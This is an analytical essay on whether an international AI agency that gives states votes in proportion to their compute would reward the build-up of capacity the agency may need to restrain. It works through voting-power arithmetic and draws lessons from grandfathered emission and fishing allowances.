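# Whether compute-weighted voting rewards the activity an AI agency should restrain

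## What compute-weighted voting is and why it is contested

Compute-weighted voting is a possible rule for an international agency on artificial intelligence (AI). Each member state would cast votes in proportion to its compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that companies and governments use to train and run AI systems. The rule would give most of the influence to the states with most of the technology, which makes it easier to imagine the United States or China accepting it. But an AI agency may have to slow the build-up of AI capacity, and awarding votes for capacity would give members another reason to build more.

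### Why governance proposals start from compute

Regulators are drawn to compute because inspectors can find and count it, unlike ideas and software, the other ingredients of AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that training one of the largest models takes huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled dual-use nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

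Compute also serves as a proxy for dangerous capability, which regulators would like to limit directly but cannot measure in time, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty to halt progress toward AI far beyond human ability. They would rather set its limits by capability, but settle for compute as "an available proxy". Better algorithms and data get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed compute threshold allows more capable models over time. Belfield accepts that large algorithmic gains, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for building institutions on compute.

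"Compute" can mean two things. The first is a state's stock of computing capacity, measured by how many chips it has or how many operations per second they can perform. Scher and colleagues count this stock in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, each capable of 989 trillion operations per second. The second is the total number of operations used to train a particular model, usually written as FLOP (floating-point operations). Compute-weighted voting would base votes on the stock, whereas many of the proposed limits apply to the training run.

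### Votes, weights and vetoes

The usual alternative to weighting is one vote per state. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) reports that in the period after the Second World War about 45% of international organisations decided by majority with equal votes, 35% by unanimity and 20% by weighted voting. The survey is rough and, by its own account, much of its information came from conversations with language models.

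Weighted voting needs a measure for allotting votes. Bodies that manage trade in a commodity have used members' exports and imports. The fusion project ITER uses contributions, which give the European Union about 45% of the votes and no other member more than about 10%. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, based votes on how much each member used the system. Compute, like exports and satellite traffic, would measure a member's activity rather than the money it pays in.

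A veto involves no counting. Its holder can stop a decision alone but cannot carry one alone.

Under any weighted rule, a member's vote share (its votes divided by all votes) may differ widely from its voting power, which is how often its vote can change an outcome. If a simple majority decides, a member with 52% of the votes decides every outcome, and the states holding the other 48% have no voting power. A member's marginal vote gain is the extra vote share it gets from one more unit of compute.

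### How existing designs divide power

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency copies the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites and promotes nuclear energy. The new agency would write safety standards, monitor compliance and spread access to the technology. Belfield doesn't give it a voting rule, and discusses voting models only for a separate project, a partnership in which the United States would build advanced AI with allies and companies. The partners could decide by consensus, by one vote per state, or by votes that rise with funding, as at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Belfield thinks all of these options risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted, and expects that the US government would make the decisions and consult its partners.

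Scher and colleagues would give control to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Both must agree to new decisions, and either can veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. The council could later admit other states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development".

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a joint project, modelled on Intelsat, to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work. Votes would follow equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that agree to stop training frontier models. Buyers could take up the remaining 23% in stages, though only countries would vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make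 them alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), describe AI chips with a built-in processor that can enforce agreed rules on what the chip may compute. In their basic version, every state in a small group of approvers must sign any change to the rules. This protects each approver against abuse, but it also lets the approver most willing to run risks set the level of caution for all. Their alternative is a vote by majority or supermajority, in which states "could have different numbers of votes". They do not say what the weights should be based on, but they expect major states to hold out for enough votes to block a change alone, which would be 34 out of 100 if a change needs 67 to pass.

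Governments have founded one body in this field, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Under Article 7, its council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two thirds of the members present and voting, according to the law professor Magliveras (2026). Members' dues depend on their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union and possibly on their level of development, but their votes do not. China and Lesotho, both among the 37 members listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, have equal votes. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and China's was the first, in November 2026, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). The organisation's functions are capacity-building,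 common standards and matching supply with demand, so it has little power to restrain anyone.

None of these five designs weights votes by compute. Forethought's joint project comes closest, because it weights votes and justifies the American share partly by American dominance in AI. But a member gains votes by investing in the joint project, and data centres it builds for itself at home add none. The US-China council also comes close, because it gives seats to the leading AI powers, and a government without a seat might see a large chip industry as a way to get one. Aarne and Petrie don't specify the measure, but compute is an obvious candidate because their scheme already relies on a registry of chips.

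### The case for counting compute

An agency can restrain only the states that join it, and weighted votes make joining more attractive to powerful states. Forethought's survey cites the International Seabed Authority, which oversees deep-sea mining, where developing countries would not accept weighted voting and the United States stayed out. The survey offers this as an impression, and one case would not prove much, but the reasoning does not depend on it. Scher and colleagues say that no agreement on AI is viable without both the United States and China. Suppose a body with the Shanghai organisation's membership and voting rule tried to limit data centres. If all 37 members voted, 25 could impose the limit on the other 12, and SESEC describes the technological capabilities of most members as limited. A government with a lot of compute would have good reason to stay out, or to leave before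 the vote.

There is also a fairness argument that those who bear the rules should have a say in them. The burdens in Scher and colleagues' draft are heavy. Each state must bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) into declared facilities, give two weeks' notice before moving chips, wait for approval, and admit inspectors. A state with no such clusters gives up very little by voting for stricter terms. The argument's weakness is that an AI disaster can also harm people in states with little compute, whose governments would have almost no voting power. Forethought concedes the same fault in its own short list of founders, which it calls "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

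The measure can also be counted, which is probably its least appreciated merit. States can quarrel over voting weights for years. In the European Union's Treaty of Nice, they bargained over the numbers without an objective formula. According to the survey, commodity organisations had an easier time because their functions were narrow and it was obvious what to count. An AI agency might be in the same position. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each party files a register of the location, type and quantity of the chips in its large clusters, and updates it at least every 90 days. The agency could calculate votes directly from this register. A state that wanted credit for its chips would have to declare them, and a rising power would gain votes as it grew, without waiting for older powers to give up theirs.

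### The objection, and what an agency might restrain

The objection arises from this automatic adjustment. If votes follow current compute, a member gains vote share by adding chips faster than the others and loses it by standing still while they build, even if no limit has been agreed. The agency would therefore reward the growth that it may have to limit, and when members voted on a limit, those that had built the most would have the most votes. The strength of the incentive depends on how much vote share each additional unit of compute brings, and on how much those votes matter compared with the profits and military advantages for which states already build.

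The answer also depends on what the agency is trying to restrain. It could limit the total amount of compute in the world, forbid only very large training runs, or act only against unsafe use, such as training a powerful model without a risk assessment or leaving it open to theft.

The objection is strongest against an agency that limits total compute, because each chip a member adds increases both its voting weight and the total the agency is meant to limit. A government that expects a cap in five years has reason to build up its compute before then, to start from a higher level and to have more say over where the cap is set.

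If the agency limits training runs, compute is a proxy for the activity it restrains. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Their articles on training and on the consolidation of chips do not limit how many chips a party may own, as long as large clusters are in monitored facilities. A state could therefore acquire many chips that only run existing models and collect votes for all of them without coming near a prohibited run.

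Governments would still have the chips, however. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need around a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations. At that rate, 1,600 would reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in a week, and 160,000 would in theory reach it in under two hours, though large clusters run less efficiently in practice. Chips that a government bought partly for the votes would shorten the time it needed to break the agreement, and so the time others had to notice and respond. Rewarding governments for acquiring the means to violate the agreement is a real fault in the rule, but a smaller one than rewarding the violation itself.

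The objection is weakest against an agency that polices only unsafe use. Belfield's agency would promote the development of frontier AI (the largest and most capable models) and ensure that it was safe. Belfield pairs it with an agreement under which states may import large quantities of advanced chips only if they comply with the agency's safeguards. Under that agreement, a growing stock of chips would not be a sign of misconduct and might even be evidence that a state had passed its inspections, so votes for compute would reward something the agency wants.

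Members would still have some incentive to be careless even there. Safety tests and security take money and time, and a member that skimped on them could use the savings to buy more chips and so gain more votes. The largest owners of compute could also use their votes to block findings against themselves. This second danger comes from who holds the votes rather than from the incentive to build, so it would remain even if no member bought another chip.

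## How much influence an extra unit of compute would buy

A hypothetical agency has four members that hold 100 units of compute between them. A has 60 units, B has 25, C has 10 and D has 5, and each casts votes in proportion to its units. Because the total is 100, each member's starting percentage of the vote equals its units of compute.

Let *x* stand for one member's compute and *X* for the total, so that the member's vote share is *x*/*X*. An extra unit raises both the top and the bottom of this fraction. If the other members' holdings stay the same, differentiating the fraction gives the marginal vote gain:

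(*X* − *x*) / *X*<sup>2</sup>

This comes to (100 − 60)/10,000, or 0.4 percentage points per unit, for A and 0.9 points for C. The formula is exact only for very small additions, but it is close enough for a whole unit. With one more unit, C would have 11 out of 101, a gain of 0.89 points. The table shows the same calculation for all four members.

| Member | Compute and vote share | Gain from one more unit of its own | Gain if another member has one unit fewer | Share if it alone stands still while the others grow by 20% |
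|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.40 points | 0.60 points | 55.6% |
| B | 25% | 0.75 points | 0.25 points | 21.7% |
| C | 10% | 0.90 points | 0.10 points | 8.5% |
| D | 5% | 0.95 points | 0.05 points | 4.2% |

A gets the least from a new unit because A already holds most of the votes that the unit dilutes. But large members usually add more units than small ones, so the rule does not necessarily give small members the stronger incentive to build. If A alone grew by 1%, it would add 0.6 of a unit and gain 0.24 points. C would gain 0.09 points from the same rate of growth.

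A also gains more when a rival loses a unit of compute (0.6 points) than when it adds one of its own (0.4 points). The same is true of any member with more than half of all compute. The United States already has the means to keep chips from others. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) describes American controls on AI chip exports to adversaries, which began in 2022, and a framework of January 2025, since rescinded, that capped exports to most of the world. American officials adopted these measures for security reasons, and compute-weighted voting would give them another reason to restrict exports. An agency that wanted less compute in the world might not mind, but the states that went without chips would have less reason to join it.

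If all four members increase their compute by 20%, they hold 72, 30, 12 and 6 units out of 120, and their vote shares stay the same. But a member that saved its money while the others built would lose votes, as the last column of the table shows.

### A contest that uses up most of the prize

Economists call this kind of rivalry a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study spending on lobbying. Each contestant's share of the prize equals its share of the total effort, and nobody gets the effort back.

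Suppose that full control of the agency is worth *V* to each member, that a share of the votes is worth the same share of *V*, and that a unit of compute costs *c*. A member who wants compute only for the votes will buy until the next unit's votes are worth no more than the unit costs:

*V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*<sup>2</sup> = *c*

With *n* equal members, each holds *X*/*n*, so *X* − *x* equals *X*(*n* − 1)/*n*. Putting this into the equation and rearranging gives total spending, *cX*:

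*cX* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*

Two members would together spend half of what control is worth, four would spend three quarters, and ten would spend nine tenths. If control is worth $100 billion and there are four members, each spends $18.75 billion and gets a quarter of the votes, worth $25 billion, for a gain of $6.25 billion. If they had all agreed to buy no chips and split the votes equally, each would have gained the full $25 billion. Most such contests waste only money, but this one would also leave the members with a large stock of chips, which may be what the agency was founded to prevent.

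The model makes the simplifying assumptions that members are equal, that they can buy as many chips as they like at a constant price, and that chips have no use except to earn votes. The last assumption is plainly false, and it makes the biggest difference.

### Adding the ordinary reasons to build

Let *B*(*x*) be everything else that a member gets from *x* units of compute, such as profits, tax revenue, scientific results and military strength. *B*′(*x*) is then the ordinary benefit of the next unit. A member that cares about both kinds of benefit builds until

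*B*′(*x*) + *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*<sup>2</sup> = *c*

Without votes, it would stop buying compute where *B*′(*x*) equals *c*. Votes lead it to buy a little more, including units that would not be worth buying for their ordinary uses alone. The size of this increase depends on *V* and on how quickly the ordinary benefit falls with each unit.

Suppose a unit costs $15 billion, which is roughly what 1% of the world's compute costs today, and control of the agency is worth $100 billion to C. The votes from C's next unit are worth $0.9 billion, so C will buy the unit even if its ordinary benefit is only $14.1 billion. If the ordinary benefit falls by $3 billion with each further unit, C buys about a third of a unit more than it would without the votes. If it falls by only $0.1 billion, C buys nearly eight more units and almost doubles its stock. The votes therefore matter most to a government that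 was already close to indifferent about building more.

Few builders now seem close to indifferent about whether to add more compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model to estimate that a 100-megawatt AI data centre earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, or about $2.4 billion a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, puts the yearly cost of a much larger site at $8.5 million per megawatt, including the cost of capital. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site costs $850 million a year, about a third of what it earns. With margins like these, companies build as fast as they can get chips, electricity and permits.

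When supply is the limit, the equation no longer determines how much anyone builds, because *B*′ is well above *c* and every buyer wants more than it can get. A government that wanted extra chips to gain votes would have to outbid another buyer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) links a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of AI chips this year to tight supply. More bidders would raise the price further and change who owns the chips, but would add little to the world total in the short run.

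### A larger share may bring no power

The analysis so far assumes that every percentage point of votes is worth the same, which would be true only if voting power rose in proportion to vote share.

Suppose the agency needs two thirds of the votes to decide anything. A and B together have 85%, and A and C have 70%, so either pair can win. A and D have only 65%, and B, C and D cannot win without A. D therefore has no voting power despite holding 5% of the votes, because any side that wins with D would also win without it.

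If D grows from five units to nine, the four extra units give it no voting power. A fifth extra unit gives it a great deal, because the total is then 105 and A and D together hold exactly two thirds.

One way to measure a member's voting power is to list the eight ways the other three could vote yes or no and count those in which that member's vote decides the outcome. The Banzhaf index is based on this count.

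| Member | D has 5 units | D has 10 units | D has 11 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (60 units) | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| B (25 units) | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| C (10 units) | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| D | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

B starts with two and a half times as much compute as C but no more power. When D reaches ten units, the main winner besides D is A, which can now pass a decision with any one partner. D's eleventh unit leaves C with no power, although C has lost no chips, because A and C together no longer reach two thirds. C could regain power by growing to 12 units, which would make D powerless again. Two small members that started well behind the leader thus have a reason to keep overtaking each other, and the smooth formula for the marginal vote gain does not show this incentive.

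For the same reason, a member can have far more compute than it needs. If the agency decided by simple majority, A could scrap 19 of its 60 units and still win every vote. Under the 85% majority that the IMF requires for its biggest decisions, C would gain a veto at 16 units, and a seventeenth would add no blocking power. The voting rule therefore gives members an incentive to build when they are just below a threshold, but not when they are far from the next one.

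A government might not calculate so precisely. The thresholds move whenever anyone builds, joins or leaves, so a cautious state would buy extra compute as a margin of safety. An agency with dozens of members would also have many more possible coalitions for a small state to tip, but that does not help small states when one member is very large. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If every state joined, and votes followed the location of the chips, the United States could meet a two-thirds threshold alone. No other state's chips would give it any power until the rest of the world held more than half as much compute as the United States. If American compute stayed at 72 units, the others would have to go from 28 units to just over 36, and each would prefer the rest to pay for the increase.

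### The price of one percentage point

Defenders of the rule can reply that all this is trivial, because nobody builds a data centre to gain votes at an international agency. The scale of private spending supports their argument. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on AI data centres in 2026, and put the worldwide total at almost $1 trillion. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, expects the 14 largest listed data-centre operators to spend close to $750 billion, up from just under $450 billion the year before. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025. These companies build for customers and would have no votes at the agency.

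Buying votes at the market price would be very expensive for a government. World AI data-centre capacity was about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026), reporting on a Stanford University study, gives almost the same number. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that building one gigawatt costs about $35 billion according to the brokerage Bernstein, and $50 billion to $60 billion according to Nvidia. At those prices, one percent of the world's capacity would have cost between $10 billion and $18 billion.

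The price has probably risen since, because the total has grown. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that the 86 sites in its database held an estimated 44% of global AI compute. The database now covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of server power. If it still covers about the same share, the world total is around 36 gigawatts, and one percent of it costs $12 billion to $21 billion. These figures are imprecise because some sources count only the power that servers use and others include cooling, but $10 billion to $20 billion per point is probably right to within a factor of two.

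A state that bought an extra percentage point of the votes would not keep it for long without buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. In a year like that, a member that started with 10% of the votes and bought no chips would end with 3.3%. To keep one percentage point, a state would have to buy about 1% of the world's new AI compute each year. At current spending, that costs nearly $10 billion a year.

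Governments normally pay far less for influence. The United Nations' regular budget for 2025, which all members fund together, was about $3.7 billion. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker 2006) found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59% when the country took one of the council's temporary seats. For a typical recipient the increase was about $16 million, which would buy roughly a thousandth of a percentage point of world compute.

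Neither comparison settles the matter, because a strong AI agency, unlike the General Assembly, could perhaps shut down a trillion-dollar industry. But if a unit costs $15 billion and brings C 0.9 points, C would buy it for the votes alone only if full control of the agency were worth at least about $1.7 trillion to C.

State programmes do not look like bids for votes either. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its planned AI "gigafactories" (large computing centres), and Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that no construction had begun a year later. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Europe was planning seven of them for about €30 billion. If that money bought a full gigawatt, Europe would gain just under three points at today's world total. Europe 2031 projects a world total of around 370 gigawatts by 2031, when the same gigawatt would add less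 than 0.3 points.

The Gulf projects are larger. Egan reports plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, an arrangement for the United Arab Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and Saudi deals involving more than $80 billion of investment. Five gigawatts was a sixth of the world's capacity at the start of 2026. If an agency counted compute by location, the Emirates could become one of its largest voters without intending to.

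### Governments can gain compute without paying for it

The Gulf case points to a weakness in the reply. A price of $10 billion to $20 billion applies only if the government pays for the chips. If votes went to the state where a data centre stands, the government would only have to persuade a company to build there rather than elsewhere, which would be much cheaper.

In a model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a typical 100-megawatt site in the United States is worth about $10 billion over its life. A site in the United Arab Emirates, the best location of the ten countries they compared, is worth only 3.5% more. A one-year delay costs the American site $543 million and drops the United States from second place to fifth. Companies choosing between countries are therefore weighing differences of a few percent.

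One percent of world compute at the start of 2026 equaled about three such sites. A government whose projects took a year longer than its rivals' could make up for the delay with about $1.6 billion in subsidies, roughly a tenth of the price of buying the compute outright. For the votes alone, the subsidies would be worthwhile to C if it valued control of the agency at about $180 billion, compared with $1.7 trillion for buying the compute. C might not need to spend public money at all if it shortened the wait for permits and grid connections, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend instead of subsidies.

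*B*′ may be steep for the world as a whole but is fairly flat when a company is choosing between two countries. The desire for votes would therefore first affect where data centres are built, and only later, if at all, how many. This is a milder problem for an agency that wants to limit total compute than the bare contest suggests. It would still be a problem, because governments would compete partly by approving projects faster, and faster approval everywhere lets companies build more.

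A rule that credited compute to the owner's home country would remove this cheap way to gain votes. It would also give the United States most of the votes for American-owned data centres abroad, while the host countries would have to supply the electricity and get no votes for them.

### Leverage that compute already brings

Policy analysts already recommend compute as a way to influence rules, even without a voting formula. In a report published by the Center for a New American Security in July 2025, Egan argues that the country that leads in deploying compute around the world will have "critical leverage over the rules and norms governing its use". A country that supplies most of the world's AI infrastructure can set conditions on acceptable use, security and monitoring, and its customers cannot easily replace their data centres to escape them. Egan compares this with American influence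 over the dollar system, which allowed Washington to have Iranian banks cut off from the SWIFT payment-messaging network in 2012.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that states with a lot of domestic compute are far better placed to shape international standards on AI safety and military use than states that rent it from abroad. They also think that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could give its holder a little of the power that OPEC members have over oil, if the holder could credibly threaten to switch that compute off.

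The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in a Forethought proposal for a joint AI project. MacAskill suggests several threats that could bring the United States to accept such a project. In one, other democracies would buy as many chips as possible and declare that they would use them only within the project. They would be buying the chips mainly as a bargaining tool, rather than for their ordinary uses. MacAskill admits that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed that AI able to do nearly all human work was close.

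These arguments show what governments could do, not that any government has bought chips for this purpose. They do make it harder to dismiss the vote motive as something no official would think of. But they are also a reason not to blame the voting rule for too much. If compute already brings influence through supply and threats, that influence is part of *B*, and states would still seek it under one vote per state. Compute-weighted voting would add only the influence that formal votes give beyond this informal leverage. That addition would be small for the United States, which already has plenty of leverage, and larger for a middle-sized state whose few data centres give it no credible threat but could change the result of a vote.

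The reply that votes are trivial is therefore mostly right at present, when chips are scarce, profits are high and no agency has much authority. It would be weaker if an agency could enforce a strict limit on training. The limit would rule out one of the main uses of the largest clusters, so the ordinary benefit of another unit would probably fall. Control of the agency would be worth far more, because the agency could enforce the limit or lift it. If that control were worth $1 trillion to C, the votes attached to C's next unit would be worth $9 billion, and C would pay $15 billion for chips that otherwise brought it only $6 billion.

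## Emission and refrigerant quotas based on past output

No agency has awarded votes for compute, but regulators have often given firms other entitlements in proportion to an activity they wanted to limit. A government that caps pollution usually divides the permitted total by giving firms free permits, called allowances, in proportion to their past emissions or output. This is called grandfathering, and the year or years that determine each firm's share are the base period. If the government keeps moving the base period forward, so that this year's activity raises a later year's entitlement, this is called updating. Compute-weighted voting on current figures would be a form of updating, so these programmes give some idea of how much people increase an activity when it earns them an entitlement.

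### Why the date of the base period matters

Suppose two firms, Early and Late, each emit 100 tonnes in 2000. Early installs cleaner equipment in 2001 and cuts its annual emissions to 60 tonnes, while Late changes nothing. In 2003 the government announces that from 2005 the two firms together may emit 120 tonnes a year. It will divide the allowances, one per tonne, in proportion to each firm's emissions in a base year.

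| Base year | Early's emissions | Late's emissions | Early's allowances | Late's allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, before Early's cut | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 2002, after the cut | 60 | 100 | 45 | 75 |
| 2004, announced in 2003 | 60 | 120 | 40 | 80 |

With 2000 as the base year, Early gets the allowances it needs. With 2002, it gets 15 fewer, only because it cut its emissions before it had to. If allowances cost €20 each, acting first costs Early €300 a year. That is unfair, but it doesn't change anyone's behaviour, because neither firm can alter its 2002 emissions now.

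If the base year is 2004, however, Late hears about it in time to act. Late can raise its emissions to 120 tonnes for that year and get five more allowances in every year that follows. Early has the same incentive to undo some of its cut. Under updating, both face this incentive every year. The gain from one more tonne is given by the formula for the marginal vote gain, multiplied by the 120 allowances on offer. For Late, which emits 100 of the 160 tonnes, the gain is 120 × 60/160<sup>2</sup>, or 0.28 of an allowance.

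Governments can avoid the problem by choosing a base period that ended before firms heard of the plan. Nash's *Allocation and Uncertainty* calls this retrospective allocation and finds it increasingly common in environmental regulation. But Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, argue that markets in pollution and fishing rights are now so familiar that nearly all users of an unregulated resource must know such a market may be created for it. They add that a government cannot use a past year if nobody measured the activity at the time. An agency that wanted to use a past base period for compute would face both difficulties.

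Governments also find it hard to keep a base period fixed. The European Union's emissions trading system, which opened in 2005, allocates allowances for several years at a time. According to Åhman, Burtraw and colleagues (2005), in *The Ten-Year Rule*, the European Commission tried to rule out updating by insisting that allowances for 2008 to 2012 depend only on what firms had done before 2005. Neuhoff, Keats Martínez and Sato (2006), in *Allocation, Incentives and Distortions*, doubted that such promises could last, because they found it hard to imagine a government in 2011 giving allowances to a power plant that had closed in 2003. But once a government stops giving allowances to closed plants, owners have a reason to keep old plants open. Åhman and colleagues proposed a compromise in which each plant's allowances would depend on its output ten years earlier. Output would still earn allowances,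 but the wait would be so long that few managers would produce more to get them.

### A race before the market opens

Costello and Grainger's model covers the years in which firms are still unregulated but think that a market may be coming. If it comes, a firm that has emitted *e* tonnes receives allowances worth

*F* + *θe*

where *F* is a fixed amount for every firm and *θ* is the extra amount for each tonne emitted. A firm that expects no market emits until one more tonne would add nothing to its profit. A firm that thinks the market will come with probability *ω*, and that values a later dollar at a fraction *δ* of a dollar today, emits until

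*π*′(*e*) = −*δωθ*

where *π*′(*e*) is the profit on the last tonne. Under grandfathering *θ* is positive, so the right-hand side is negative. The firm therefore emits some tonnes at a loss, because it expects to get the money back in allowances. Costello and Grainger call this a race for allocation. Their result does not depend on the market ever opening, only on firms believing that it might.

To see how large the effect could be, they simulated a market in fishing rights on the high seas, where few rules limit the catch. They used satellite tracking of 4,898 vessels in 2018 and treated each as a firm. They inferred each vessel's productivity from its estimated catch, then calculated how much it would catch before the market opened under different expectations.

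| What vessels expect | Fish stock (million tonnes) | Yearly catch (million tonnes) | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No market | 32 | 4.8 | $3.6 billion |
| A market with grandfathered rights | 18 | 3.4 | $1.8 billion |
| A market with reverse grandfathering | 38 | 5.0 | $4.1 billion |
| The market opens at once | 51 | 4.6 | $4.8 billion |

In the grandfathering case, each tonne caught before the market opens earns rights worth $500 later, or $450 after discounting. Fish sell for $1,500 a tonne, so fishers behave as if the price were 30% higher. They fish harder, the stock falls by 45%, and they eventually catch less than they would have if they had expected no market. When the market opens, the regulator starts with fewer fish and needs years longer to rebuild the stock.

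These numbers come from a model, and some look doubtful. The unregulated fleet in the simulation earns $3.6 billion a year, but Costello and Grainger cite an estimate that high-seas fishing brings in about $7.7 billion and costs between $6.2 billion and $8.0 billion, which would leave a profit of at most $1.5 billion. They also assume that every vessel's operator is certain the market will come. A University of Wisconsin–Madison profile of Grainger lists measuring real anticipation effects among the goals of later research.

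The halving of profits would not carry over to compute, because chips, unlike fish, do not become scarcer when someone else has more of them. The extra effort does carry over, since states that expected an agency to allocate votes by compute would have a reason to build more compute before the agency existed, when nobody would have the authority to stop them.

Past behaviour does suggest that people act on this kind of expectation. Costello and Grainger cite a study that found that releases of chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, rose in anticipation of the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Another study found that fishing more than doubled in an area due to become a marine reserve. In both cases, though, people were trying to get ahead of a ban rather than earn a larger entitlement.

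Some defenders of grandfathering favor the incentive it creates. Anderson, Arnason and Libecap (2011), in *Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management*, argue that fishers who expect to keep their rights will invest more in finding and improving stocks. Compute-weighted voting would likewise encourage investment in compute, which would suit an agency that wanted more of it in safe hands. The race to accumulate compute is harmful only if the agency will have to limit it.

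### Reverse grandfathering and the largest holders

Costello and Grainger propose making *θ* negative, which they call reverse grandfathering. Every firm starts with the same fixed amount and loses some of it for each tonne it emits before the market opens. If the deduction is exactly right, unregulated firms emit only as much as they would if they already had to pay for each tonne. In the fishery, the right to catch a tonne would trade at $594 once the market opened, so the ideal deduction is $594/0.9, or $660 a tonne.

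Vessel owners can refuse the free rights and buy all they need when the market opens. Owners of the most productive vessels have the most to gain by refusing, because their large catches would use up most of the fixed amount. If *F* is zero, everyone refuses. If *F* is $450,000, the owners of about 60% of vessels accept, and the rest go on fishing as before. The best rule that needs no public money gives each vessel rights worth $809,000, less $300 for each tonne it has caught. A vessel with an average catch of about 1,000 tonnes would get rights worth roughly $500,000, while one that had caught 2,700 tonnes would get nothing.

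Under this rule, 81% of vessels would be better off than with no market. The other 19% are the most productive, and Costello and Grainger concede that their owners might have enough political influence to block the rule.

States with large holdings of compute would have a stronger case for refusing, and an easier way to do it. In the four-member agency, A has 60 units of compute, B has 25, C has 10 and D has 5. Suppose each member starts with 30 votes and loses one for every five units. A then has 18 votes out of 100, B has 25, C has 28 and D has 29. A would prefer one vote per state, which would give it 25%. Whatever the size of the deduction, members with more compute than average end up with fewer votes than average, so any of them that finds equal votes unacceptable will like this rule even less.

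The model assumes that a regulator can make a fishing vessel that refuses its free rights buy rights when the market opens. But a state can stay outside an agency altogether. If A stayed out, the agency would cover only 40% of the compute in the example. A real agency without the United States would cover even less.

The fixed amounts need not be equal, though, because the incentive comes entirely from the deduction. An agency could start A with 66 votes, B with 27.5, C with 11 and D with 5.5, then deduct one vote for every ten units of compute. This would leave them with 60, 25, 10 and 5 votes, the same shares as under compute-weighted voting, but a member that added compute would lose votes instead of gaining them. A might accept this as a starting point, but C probably would not if it hoped to catch up, because building more would never raise its share.

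Either version would also give members a reason to hide chips, whereas compute-weighted voting gives them a reason to declare their chips. The agency would therefore depend much more on its inspectors.

### Cement plants that produced more to keep their allowances

The best-measured example of firms changing their output to gain an entitlement comes from the European cement industry. From 2013 the EU gave cement plants free emission allowances based on their historical production. A plant that produced at least half its historical level one year received its full allocation the next. Below half it received 50%, below a quarter it received 25%, and below a tenth it received none. Output in 2012 determined the allowances for 2013.

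*EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) shows what this meant for a plant with a historical output of one million tonnes of clinker, the main ingredient of cement. An owner who expected to make only 400,000 tonnes could double the plant's free allowances by making another 100,000. At a carbon price of about €8 a tonne, the extra allowances were worth €2.9 million, of which €0.64 million would cover the extra emissions. The owner would profit unless making and disposing of the extra clinker lost more than about €2.3 million.

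Branger and colleagues used earlier output, local demand and the features of each plant to estimate how much clinker 246 plants would have made in 2012 without the thresholds. Actual output was 6.4 million tonnes higher, a difference of about 5% of EU production, and the extra clinker added about 5.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Output was 28% above the estimate in Spain and 56% above it in Greece. Demand had collapsed in both countries, so many plants were just below a threshold. In the countries with weak demand, the rule cut the allowances of only 20 plants when it should have cut those of 50.

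Local builders had little use for all this clinker, so companies exported some of it. Net clinker exports from the weak-demand countries rose from 1.9 million tonnes in 2011 to 6.2 million in 2012, mostly to Africa and Latin America. Companies also put more clinker into their cement in place of cheaper and cleaner ingredients. Some moved production between their own plants. A Portuguese company raised one plant's output from 34% to 64% of its historical level while cutting output at its two others, which stayed above half of theirs. Such a move can change where output is counted with little change in the company's total, much as when governments compete to host the same data centres.

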